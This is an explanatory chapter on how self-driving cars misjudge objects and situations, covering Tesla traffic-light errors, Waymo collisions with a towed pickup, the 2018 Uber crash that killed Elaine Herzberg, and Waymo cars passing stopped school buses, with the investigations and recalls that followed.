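The four errors differ in how much the detector got wrong. The moon and the Burger King sign are not traffic signals, so more training images of moons and restaurant signs should help. The billboard did show a stop sign, though only a picture of one. The detector was arguably right about the truck, as the short blog post *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021) points out, because the truck really was carrying traffic lights. Like "vehicle" for the chicken coop, the label would be correct for an inventory of the truck's cargo but wrong for applying the rule about stopping at signals.

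A self-driving car cannot safely ignore every unlit traffic light. Many American states require drivers to treat a light at a junction that has gone dark in a power cut as a stop sign, whereas an unlit light on the back of a truck can be ignored. The car must also identify which working lights apply to it. At a large junction a driver may see half a dozen, some for the turning lane and some for the cross street, and only one or two apply to the driver's own lane.

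### Four sources of context

Software can look for the missing context in a map, an estimate of distance, an object's movement over time or a second kind of sensor. The table gives a rough judgement of which of these could have exposed each error, assuming each happened away from a junction.

| Object | Map | Distance | Movement over time | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low moon | Yes | Yes | Yes, it never gets nearer | Yes, no laser pulse returns |
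| Stop sign on a billboard | Yes | Only if the picture is the wrong size | No, it stands still | Perhaps, from the panel around it |
| Burger King sign | Yes | Perhaps, from its size and height | No, it stands still | Perhaps, from its shape |
| Lights on a truck | Yes | No, the distance is plausible | Yes, they move with the truck | Yes, they sit on a moving vehicle |

A map helps by changing how much evidence the software should require. Suppose a real signal is 1,000 times more likely than a look-alike to produce a given patch of an image. At a mapped junction, where the odds of a signal in that position were already even, the image raises the probability to 99.9%. On a stretch of motorway where only one candidate in a million is genuine, the same image raises the probability to only 0.1%, so the car should drive on.

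The same arithmetic would lead a car to ignore a real red light that a road crew had set up on that motorway the night before. In the owner's-manual chapter *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, Tesla warns that even its latest maps lack some traffic lights and stop signs. The feature therefore relies heavily on its cameras and may ignore a junction that they cannot see. At some T-junctions, the car instead relies on the map to determine where to stop, and Tesla cautions in *Stop Signs and Road Markings* that it may fail to do so. Maps can also contribute to failures in cars that depend on them more. After one of its driverless cars hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley in 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled both the software and the map on 672 driving systems, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024).

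A single camera image records an object's direction and apparent size, but software has to infer its distance. The moon, about 384,000 kilometres away, is just over half a degree across in the sky. A standard American traffic-light lens, 30 centimetres wide, looks the same size from about 33 metres. Software that mistakes the moon for such a lens will therefore place it at an ordinary distance for a traffic light, so the estimated distance does not reveal the mistake.

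Tracking over time can correct that mistake quickly. A car at 100 km/h covers half of those 33 metres in 0.6 seconds, after which a real lens would look twice as wide and the moon would look the same. The screen in the moon video suggests that the software did not make this check or gave it too little weight. It seems to have placed a light at a fixed point on the road, shown the car passing it, and then detected the moon again. The truck's cargo may have produced its stream of lights in the same way. If the software assumes that traffic lights stand still, every new detection of a light moving at 80 mph leaves another imaginary light on the road behind the truck.

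Ignoring every signal that moves would cause new errors, because drivers must obey the stop sign that swings out from the side of a school bus. Tracking also takes time, and when a lorry pulls aside and reveals a red light, the car may have less than a second of images to work with.

Lidar measures distance directly, but it cannot distinguish red from green, and it detects both a stop sign and a billboard as flat panels. Radar measures speed well but resolves small objects poorly. A car therefore needs cameras to read the colour of a signal, even if it has other sensors. Direct sunlight, a hill or a vehicle close in front can prevent cameras from doing this, as Tesla tells its owners. Software can be designed to detect when a camera's view is poor. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is investigating Tesla over failures of that function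 in glare, fog and dust. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from its first stage to an engineering analysis.

### The pickup in Phoenix

Two collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023 show that a car can also go wrong after it has detected an object. Both involved driverless taxis run by Waymo, which equips them with cameras, radar and lidar. A tow truck was driving along the shared turn lane in the middle of a road, pulling a pickup truck backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the ordinary lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, which was still straddling the lanes. Both Waymo cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup.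 Neither had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) that the towed pickup's rearmost axle had "a significant steer angle applied". The pickup was travelling backwards, so this was its front axle, and its front wheels were presumably on the road and turned to one side. Wheels in that position keep pushing a vehicle sideways, so the pickup stayed at an angle, partly in the next lane, instead of settling into line as a trailer does on a straight road.

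In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blamed this "persistent orientation mismatch" for a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion. Neither document reports that the cars failed to detect the pickup. On Waymo's account, perception seems to have worked and the forecast was still wrong, unlike in the sofa example, where a wrong label led to the wrong forecast.

Waymo did not publish the path its software predicted for the pickup. The software may have predicted that the pickup would travel in the direction it was pointing, as vehicles normally do, or that it would swing back into line behind the tow truck. The filing's statement that the pickup was "persistently not tracking behind" the truck fits the second explanation a little better.

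Such an error could last until the collision. Suppose the Waymo car is 14 metres behind the pickup and closing at 10 km/h, or 2.8 metres per second, so it will hit the pickup in five seconds unless one of them changes course or speed. The software predicts that the pickup will be out of the lane in two seconds, so the planner has no reason to brake. Two seconds later the pickup has not moved over, but the software, using the same angle and the same assumptions, again predicts that it will be clear in two seconds. After four seconds the gap is 2.8 metres. A human driver who had never heard of a steered rear axle would probably notice that the pickup was staying in the lane and keep back. Software can do something similar if it compares its earlier predictions with what happened and allows for a wider range of paths when they are wrong. Waymo did not say whether its repair worked this way.

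The second collision is more troubling than the first because cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same scene, as these two did within minutes. Two human drivers might both misjudge the pickup, but their mistakes would be largely independent. Shared software also allows the same fix to be installed on every car. Waymo began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January 2024.

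Waymo filed the recall, which covered 444 driving systems, in February, after it had finished the software fix. A software recall is a formal report of a safety defect that is fixed by changing software, and it need not take any vehicle off the road. Waymo called such encounters "exceptionally rare", which is plausible given that its cars had by then driven more than 10 million miles without a driver. But a fleet that drives that far will meet many other situations that are each about as rare. Engineers call these the long tail. Together they are common, and the rarity of one towed pickup can't be used to estimate how often they occur in total.

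### Braking for nothing and missing a red light

Braking for the moon is a false acceptance, and driving through a red light is a false rejection. The trade-off between these errors is the same as for wake words. Business Insider wrote that it was arguably safer for Teslas to recognise too many signals than too few, and Tesla's original design was similarly cautious. In 2020 the feature slowed the car for every traffic light it detected, including green ones and ones that were switched off, until the driver confirmed that the car should continue.

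The best evidence on the consequences of unnecessary braking comes from another NHTSA investigation, into sudden slowing that drivers called "phantom braking". It covered about 695,000 Teslas from 2021 and 2022, and the typical complaint involved an empty lane on a fast, sunny road with shadows across it, rather than a mistaken traffic signal. The agency closed the case in June 2026 with *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), in which it counted about 25,900 incidents and no collisions. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds. That deceleration ranges from about 0.15 g, which passengers would barely remark on, to about 0.9 g, which is close to an emergency stop.

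Missed signals look much worse. By October 2025, NHTSA had identified six crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes injured people. In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man, Stephen Field. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. That alone does not establish whether the software missed the sign or detected it and failed to stop.

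These figures support Business Insider's view for a car with an attentive driver, but they don't apply as easily to a car without one. Drivers who experienced phantom braking usually cancelled it within a second or two by pressing the accelerator. Nobody in a driverless taxi can do that, and a taxi that stopped fully on a motorway because of the moon would be in far more danger than one that briefly lost 15 mph. Tesla warns that stopping at a green light can cause a collision. Frequent false alarms may also teach drivers to override the car out of habit, even when it is right.

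The choice of threshold also matters less than the quality of the detector. A driver in Houston complained to NHTSA that one car was making both errors, "proceeding through red lights and stopping at green lights", as AutoGuide reported in *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD*. A system that confuses red with green needs better perception or a better way of matching signals to lanes, because changing the threshold cannot fix that problem.

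### Tesla's newer software and the federal investigation

Tesla's system has changed a lot since the moon video. In mid-2021 the company began moving from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and NHTSA found that some of the phantom-braking data matched the timing of that switch. Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce the problem. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, though complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity. In 2024 Tesla rebuilt FSD around a neural network that turns camera images into driving commands, replacing much of the hand-written code.

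In February 2025 Tesla added an improved occupancy network to the software behind Summon, which moves a car at low speed without anyone in the driver's seat. A second network, for detecting objects, followed in November, according to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). An occupancy network estimates which parts of the surrounding space are filled, whatever fills them, so it can help a car avoid a sofa that has no category of its own. It helps less with the lights on the truck, because the difficulty there was interpreting the lights rather than detecting them.

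Tesla now also runs cars without a driver. Its Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, entered commercial service in Austin in September 2026, and NHTSA estimates the company's robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that this number includes cars not yet carrying passengers.

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into how the supervised version of FSD handles signals and lanes. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), covers about 2.9 million cars. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most described cars entering junctions on a red light or moving into oncoming lanes. Others described cars going straight on from a turn-only lane.

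Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to investigators that the fault was repeatable. Tesla acted to address the problem there. As with the Burger King sign, fixing the problem at one known location may leave the general weakness in place.

Some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light before driving into the junction. According to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), this suggests that the cameras had detected the light and the software had then made a bad decision. That is possible, but a car might also stop for the correct light and then set off when a neighbouring lane's signal turned green, because it had identified the colour correctly but matched the signal to the wrong lane. Either way, the driver has little warning, because few people expect a car that is waiting properly at a red light to move off.

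In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), requesting data that could distinguish between these explanations. For every crash, Tesla had to state how the software had classified the signals and lane markings, whether it was correct, and whether the cameras and the map disagreed. The letter listed 80 complaints and reports and extended the inquiry to signals at railway crossings. It also asked how many miles customers had driven with FSD engaged, which is needed to turn the reports into a rate. By May 2026, Tesla put the worldwide total above 10 billion miles, according to Sina. Dividing the 80 reports by that figure would understate how often violations occur, because drivers who brake in time at a red light seldom write to a regulator.

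Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but the company obtained several extensions for parts of them, including one to 9 March for video and other crash data (Electrek, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) set a deadline of 17 April for the last part, Tesla's detailed account of the crashes. In early September the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

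## The pedestrian with a bicycle in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. The car had detected her in good time but predicted her movement wrongly, the same kind of error that led Waymo cars to hit a towed pickup in Phoenix. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026).

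The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system (ADS), including a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was driving itself along a test route, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

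### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right. The radar first detected her when the car was about 107 metres away. In the table, "other" is the software's label for an unknown object, and "static" means the software predicted that she would stay where she was.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
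| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
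| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software did not predict that the pedestrian would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds before impact, that was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency but suppressed braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

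### Starting again with each new label

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already located it. The goal depended on the object's class, so a vehicle or bicycle in a lane normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, the software stopped using the tracking history whenever the object's class changed.

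Each time the label switched, the software treated Herzberg as a new object. It could not calculate speed or direction from a single position, so it usually predicted that the object would stay put. If the label lasted for another few readings, the software had some history again, but it also applied the goal for that class and predicted that the supposed vehicle or bicycle would travel up the left lane, parallel to the car. The forecasts alternated between these two while Herzberg walked steadily across the road.

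The pedestrian's actual movement was simple. Judging by the lane widths, she covered about nine metres between first detection and impact, at a brisk walking pace of 1.6 metres per second. Without knowing what she was, the system could have estimated that speed from two sightings a second apart, then projected her path in a straight line to predict that she would be in the car's lane when the car arrived.

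The NTSB does not explain why Uber discarded the history. Uber may have done so because a change of class sometimes means the tracker has mixed up two objects, such as a parked car and a person stepping out from behind it. The car's past positions would then give a false speed for the person. That would justify some doubt about the old positions, but hardly discarding them several times in a second.

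The lost history is only part of the explanation. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept the label "bicycle", so it had up to a second of history to use, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Its assumption about where bicycles go seems to have outweighed the evidence that this one was moving sideways.

### A traffic law used as a forecast

The correct label might not have been enough either. The software gave pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only from their observed speed, and only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. That prediction thus depended entirely on the tracking history, which the software deleted whenever it changed the person's classification.

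The NTSB gives two slightly different accounts of how the software's assumption about crosswalks affected its handling of Herzberg. In one passage, it attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it says the software could identify pedestrians anywhere but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking, and it attributes the misclassification to the general difficulty of identifying objects. The second account fits the detailed description of the software better. If it is right, the software applied the assumption when interpreting what it had detected, and a perfect classifier would not have removed it.

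The assumption resembles Arizona law. Between neighbouring junctions with traffic signals, pedestrians may cross only at a marked crosswalk, and anyone who crosses elsewhere must give way to vehicles. The software used something like this legal requirement to predict how pedestrians would behave. But Arizona law also requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway", which they can't do without expecting some pedestrians to break the crossing rules.

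Uber knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company also trained operators for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. The street had conflicting cues for pedestrians. Signs on the central reservation directed them to the crosswalk, 116 metres away, but brick paving in the shape of an X looked like a path to the place where Herzberg crossed. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

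### One second without braking

Uber called the one-second delay action suppression. It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or jerk, the rate of change in braking, above 5 metres per second cubed. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over, but the software did not warn them that the delay had begun.

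Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms making the car brake violently for no reason. The worry was reasonable, because other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, although the NTSB does not report how many of those crashes followed unnecessary braking. The delay made the car less likely to brake for a hazard that wasn't there, but it also made the car respond late to every real hazard, and at 43 mph a car travels 19 metres in a second.

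If the danger remained after the one-second delay, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within the two limits. Otherwise it sounded the alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. If avoiding a collision already requires too much braking, it will usually require even more a second later. So unless the obstacle moved or the first reading was wrong, the delay tended to lead to gradual slowing in the cases that most needed hard braking.

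The limit on jerk mattered about as much as the delay. With jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to build up to the permitted maximum, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even if the car had braked at once, it would have hit the pedestrian at 30 to 35 mph. Under the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber later adopted, the impact would have been at a little over 20 mph, which a pedestrian is far more likely to survive. Before those last 1.2 seconds, the software had spent 4.4 seconds predicting the wrong path, and gentle braking early in that period would have prevented the crash.

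### The operator, the brakes and the company

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. Investigators who visited at the same hour found the street lighting adequate, although the road looks almost black in video from the car.

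Her distraction was also a foreseeable result of the job. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people are bad at watching for failures that rarely happen. They tend to pay less attention as automation improves, an effect known as automation complacency. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put a second employee in each car. After a new tablet made it easier to record events, Uber removed that person, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

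The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its ADS was driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system braked 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber's software had recognised the emergency only 0.2 seconds later than that, but Volvo's system braked immediately and hard, which gave her time to walk clear.

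Those results are probably somewhat optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and its pedestrian braking was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

NTSB found that an inadequate safety culture lay behind these decisions. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) cites an earlier analysis that described undue pressure to deliver a working system and too much reliance on the safety driver. Arizona required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car. NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing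 factor, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have influenced.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, as Ryan et al. recount. But the operator was held criminally liable, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*.

### How much ambiguity explains

A person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a bicycle, and the software did not keep either classification for long. This ambiguity was a cause of the crash in the sense that, without it, the software would have kept its tracking history and the car might have predicted the crossing.

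But the software's only uncertainty was about what Herzberg was. It tracked her position, which the car most needed to know to avoid her, until the crash. Uber's rules for each label turned this otherwise harmless uncertainty into a wrong prediction of her path. Unlike the closed-set classifier that had to call a sofa a vehicle, this one could label an object "other", but the software then treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the way. It would have been more cautious to assume that an unknown object might move.

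People walk bicycles across roads in every city, so it is hard to count this crash as part of the long tail. The NTSB accepted that a system under development would misclassify things and faulted Uber for having too little in place to catch the mistakes. Bruce Landsberg, its vice chairman, called the event "a crash that was predictable and avoidable". The evidence supports him, since an attentive operator or the Volvo's own braking system would probably have prevented the crash even with no improvement to Uber's classifier.

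### What Uber changed and what regulators did

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then, the software kept an object's history when its class changed and could predict that a pedestrian would cross the road at any point. Uber had also removed action suppression and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable impact. It had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's systems could stay on, put two people in each car again, and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away.

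Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. But Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied. The simulation also combined all the changes, including better classification, so it does not show whether keeping the history alone would have been enough. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after it removed the delay, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, when a car has far more time to check what it has detected.

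The NTSB recommended that Uber finish its formal system for managing safety, and that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test, with experts reviewing each plan. It also asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from developers and evaluate each one. These assessments were voluntary, and only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone.

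NHTSA (2020) declined, arguing in a letter to the Board that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such information and that voluntary disclosure was the "best and quickest way" to achieve transparency and safety. The first point had some merit, since a regulator can't easily grade reports without a standard, but it is a weaker reason for not collecting the reports at all. Companies and standards bodies have written several standards since then. A list published by NHTSA still showed both recommendations as open in mid-2026. According to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the recommendation to Uber was closed in April 2024, after another developer had bought Uber's self-driving division.

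### Planning around an object of uncertain class

Labels still change as an object moves. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that classified 47 of 48 road users correctly for most of the time it tracked them. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, who looked as narrow as a pedestrian. Even correctly classified objects could change labels while the system was estimating their size. The paper suggests choosing the most likely class over the whole track. That would have kept the label stable in Tempe, but the system would still have predicted the wrong path if the label had been "vehicle".

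Another approach is to pass on the probability of every class instead of one label. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) compared two nearly identical prediction models, only one of which kept the class probabilities in each object's history. On a dataset with uncertain classes, the best of five predicted paths was on average 0.63 metres from the true path over three seconds for the model with class probabilities, and 0.72 metres for the one without.

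Their planner turns each predicted path into a region that the car must avoid. It first draws an ellipse that should contain the other road user's centre with a chosen probability, then enlarges it to allow for the size of both vehicles. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction, with a standard deviation of σ, the ellipse is a circle with this radius:

radius = σ × √(−2 ln(1 − p))

For a probability p of 95%, the radius is 2.45σ. An uncertainty of 0.2 metres adds about half a metre of clearance, and an uncertainty of one metre adds about two and a half. The planner applies this rule to every path the prediction model generates, including unlikely ones. In Tempe, even a 10% chance that the "bicycle" was crossing the road would have forced the car to allow for it. The method works only if the model generates that path, and Uber's software usually did not.

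Shah and colleagues found that the model with class probabilities also led to better driving in complex simulated scenes, where each decision affected what happened next. However, the dataset used for those simulations contained no class uncertainty, so the result gives little evidence of how the method would handle a person with a bicycle.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) separates uncertainty about where an object is from uncertainty about what it is. An uncertain position enlarges the region that the car must avoid, while an uncertain class mainly helps determine whether the car sends the problem to more powerful computers in the cloud. In Tempe, the object's class was more uncertain than its position, and an answer from the cloud would have had to arrive within a few seconds. *Learning Probabilistic Obstacle Spaces from Data-driven Uncertainty using Neural Networks* (2024) constructs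 the regions to avoid from data, without a model of how the obstacle moves, so the car would not first have to classify the motion as a cyclist's or a pedestrian's.

All of these methods depend on the car continuing to use what it has already observed. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. It had lost track of her at the moment of impact, when she was too close for the lidar to detect properly. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), when the car drove on, it still had recent data showing that it had probably struck a pedestrian.

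## Robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025–2026

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Often the car slowed down or stopped first, then drove on while the red lights were still flashing. It had evidently detected the bus, as Uber's car had detected Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Waymo traced the fault to a conflict between two of its own rules and changed the software, but incidents continued, and a year later federal investigators were still trying to find out why.

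### When drivers must stop

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a stopped school bus, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo*. The bus driver turns on flashing red lights and swings out a stop sign, called the stop arm, from the left side of the bus. In Texas, traffic in both directions normally has to stop. Under section 545.066 of the state's Transportation Code, drivers may go again only when the bus starts moving again, its driver signals them to proceed or the lights go off.

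State laws differ on whether oncoming drivers must stop for a school bus. Texas exempts them if a barrier or a strip closed to vehicles separates the two directions, but not if only a left-turn lane does. California exempts them on any road with two or more lanes each way, even if only paint divides it. New York requires them to stop even on a divided highway. A company that expands from San Francisco to Austin therefore has to change the rule its cars follow, and its maps have to distinguish a turn lane from a median.

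Apart from these exceptions, the rule is one of the clearest in traffic law. Red lights are either flashing or not, whereas a term like "safe distance" is vague. A yellow bus with its stop arm out falls within what Hart called the core of settled meaning.

### Getting out of the bus's way

In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired a video of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus (Wessling, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, 2025). The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus. It crossed in front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, then turned left and drove down the other side, past the stop arm. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 2,000 cars (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

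Waymo explained the problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA in December. Its cars have features that stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could determine that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove the car forward to clear the way, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

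These features were not new, but the cars began to behave this way only with the software release of 20 August, which changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking a bus.

A change in prediction can reverse a planner's choice between two rules even if the rules stay the same. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 10 to passing a stopped school bus. Blocking a priority vehicle has a penalty of 20, multiplied by the probability that the vehicle is trying to move. If the old prediction method puts that probability at 10%, waiting has a penalty of 2 and the car stays where it is. If the new method puts it at 60% in the same scene, waiting has a penalty of 12 and the car passes the bus. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's planner may compare the rules in some other way. But any planner that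 trades one rule against the other depends on accurate predictions, and an engineer who tested the new method only on forecasts of ordinary traffic could easily miss the effect.

The norm conflict existed in the software but hardly in law. A bus driver who has put out the stop arm wants other vehicles to stay stopped, so a car that waits isn't impeding the bus. The two duties would conflict in law if, for example, an ambulance came up behind the waiting car. Waymo's filing mentions "another priority vehicle" but does not indicate how many of the incidents involved one.

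The updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. In the example, the car would now wait whether the prediction was 10% or 60%. It still has to determine whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on.

### Repairs and further incidents

The main dates come from Waymo's filing and from the correspondence between NHTSA, Waymo and the Austin Independent School District.

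| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August software widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then passes before the stop arm is back in |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo's cars receive 12 citations related to the fault |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
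| 20 November | The Austin district writes about 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing a rise in the number of its cars that passed school buses with the stop arm out. As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, the company filed the recall only after it had updated every car.

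The Austin district did not accept that the fix had worked. Its letter asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children are usually picked up and dropped off, and on 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would, in an email headed *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025). Stopping at those times would have narrowed the cars' operational design domain and meant losing several hours of service every school day, but it would have reduced the danger whatever the cause, which was still in doubt. Waymo kept its cars running, as Good Morning America reported when the company announced the recall.

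The district told NHTSA that five of the incidents had happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo did not finish installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. That cannot explain an incident on 1 December, which the district cited as evidence that the changes had not solved the problem (Fox Business, *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*).

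In December Waymo also tested its software on the district's own school buses, but by mid-January the district's count had risen to 24, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A rough calculation suggests the rate had changed little. The first 19 incidents fell in about 13 weeks of school, or 1.5 a week. At that rate, the next five or so school weeks would have produced about seven more incidents, and the district recorded five. Chance alone could easily account for the difference.

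Some of the incidents may not have been caused by the fault that Waymo repaired. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine passes since May 2025, more than three months before the August software release, according to Education Week (2026). If any of the nine happened before the release, the new prediction method did not cause them. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault across all its cities, fewer than the 19 incidents in Austin alone, but some of those incidents may have led to no citation, or police may have attributed them to the same behaviour later.

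### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) describes in detail one incident that happened after the fix, on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. A school bus heading west had stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out.

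An empty Waymo car coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a distant human advises a driverless car but does not drive it. While the car waited, a fourth vehicle passed in the eastbound lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The vehicle behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them not Waymo's, and nobody crashed.

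The street has two through-lanes in each direction and an eastbound left-turn lane, with no median. On such a road, an oncoming car has to stop in Texas but could lawfully drive on in California. Nothing published suggests that Waymo's software applied the California rule here. The car stopped and sent a question about the signals, not the road, which is evidence that the software did not apply that rule.

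The agent's answer was wrong, but it is unclear what the agent misjudged. The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and the agent could have meant "No" to either part. The NTSB has not published what the agent could see. Passing vehicles may have blocked part of the view, and four drivers passing without stopping might have made it seem that the bus was not loading. Asking the two questions separately would at least have left a clearer record of the mistake.

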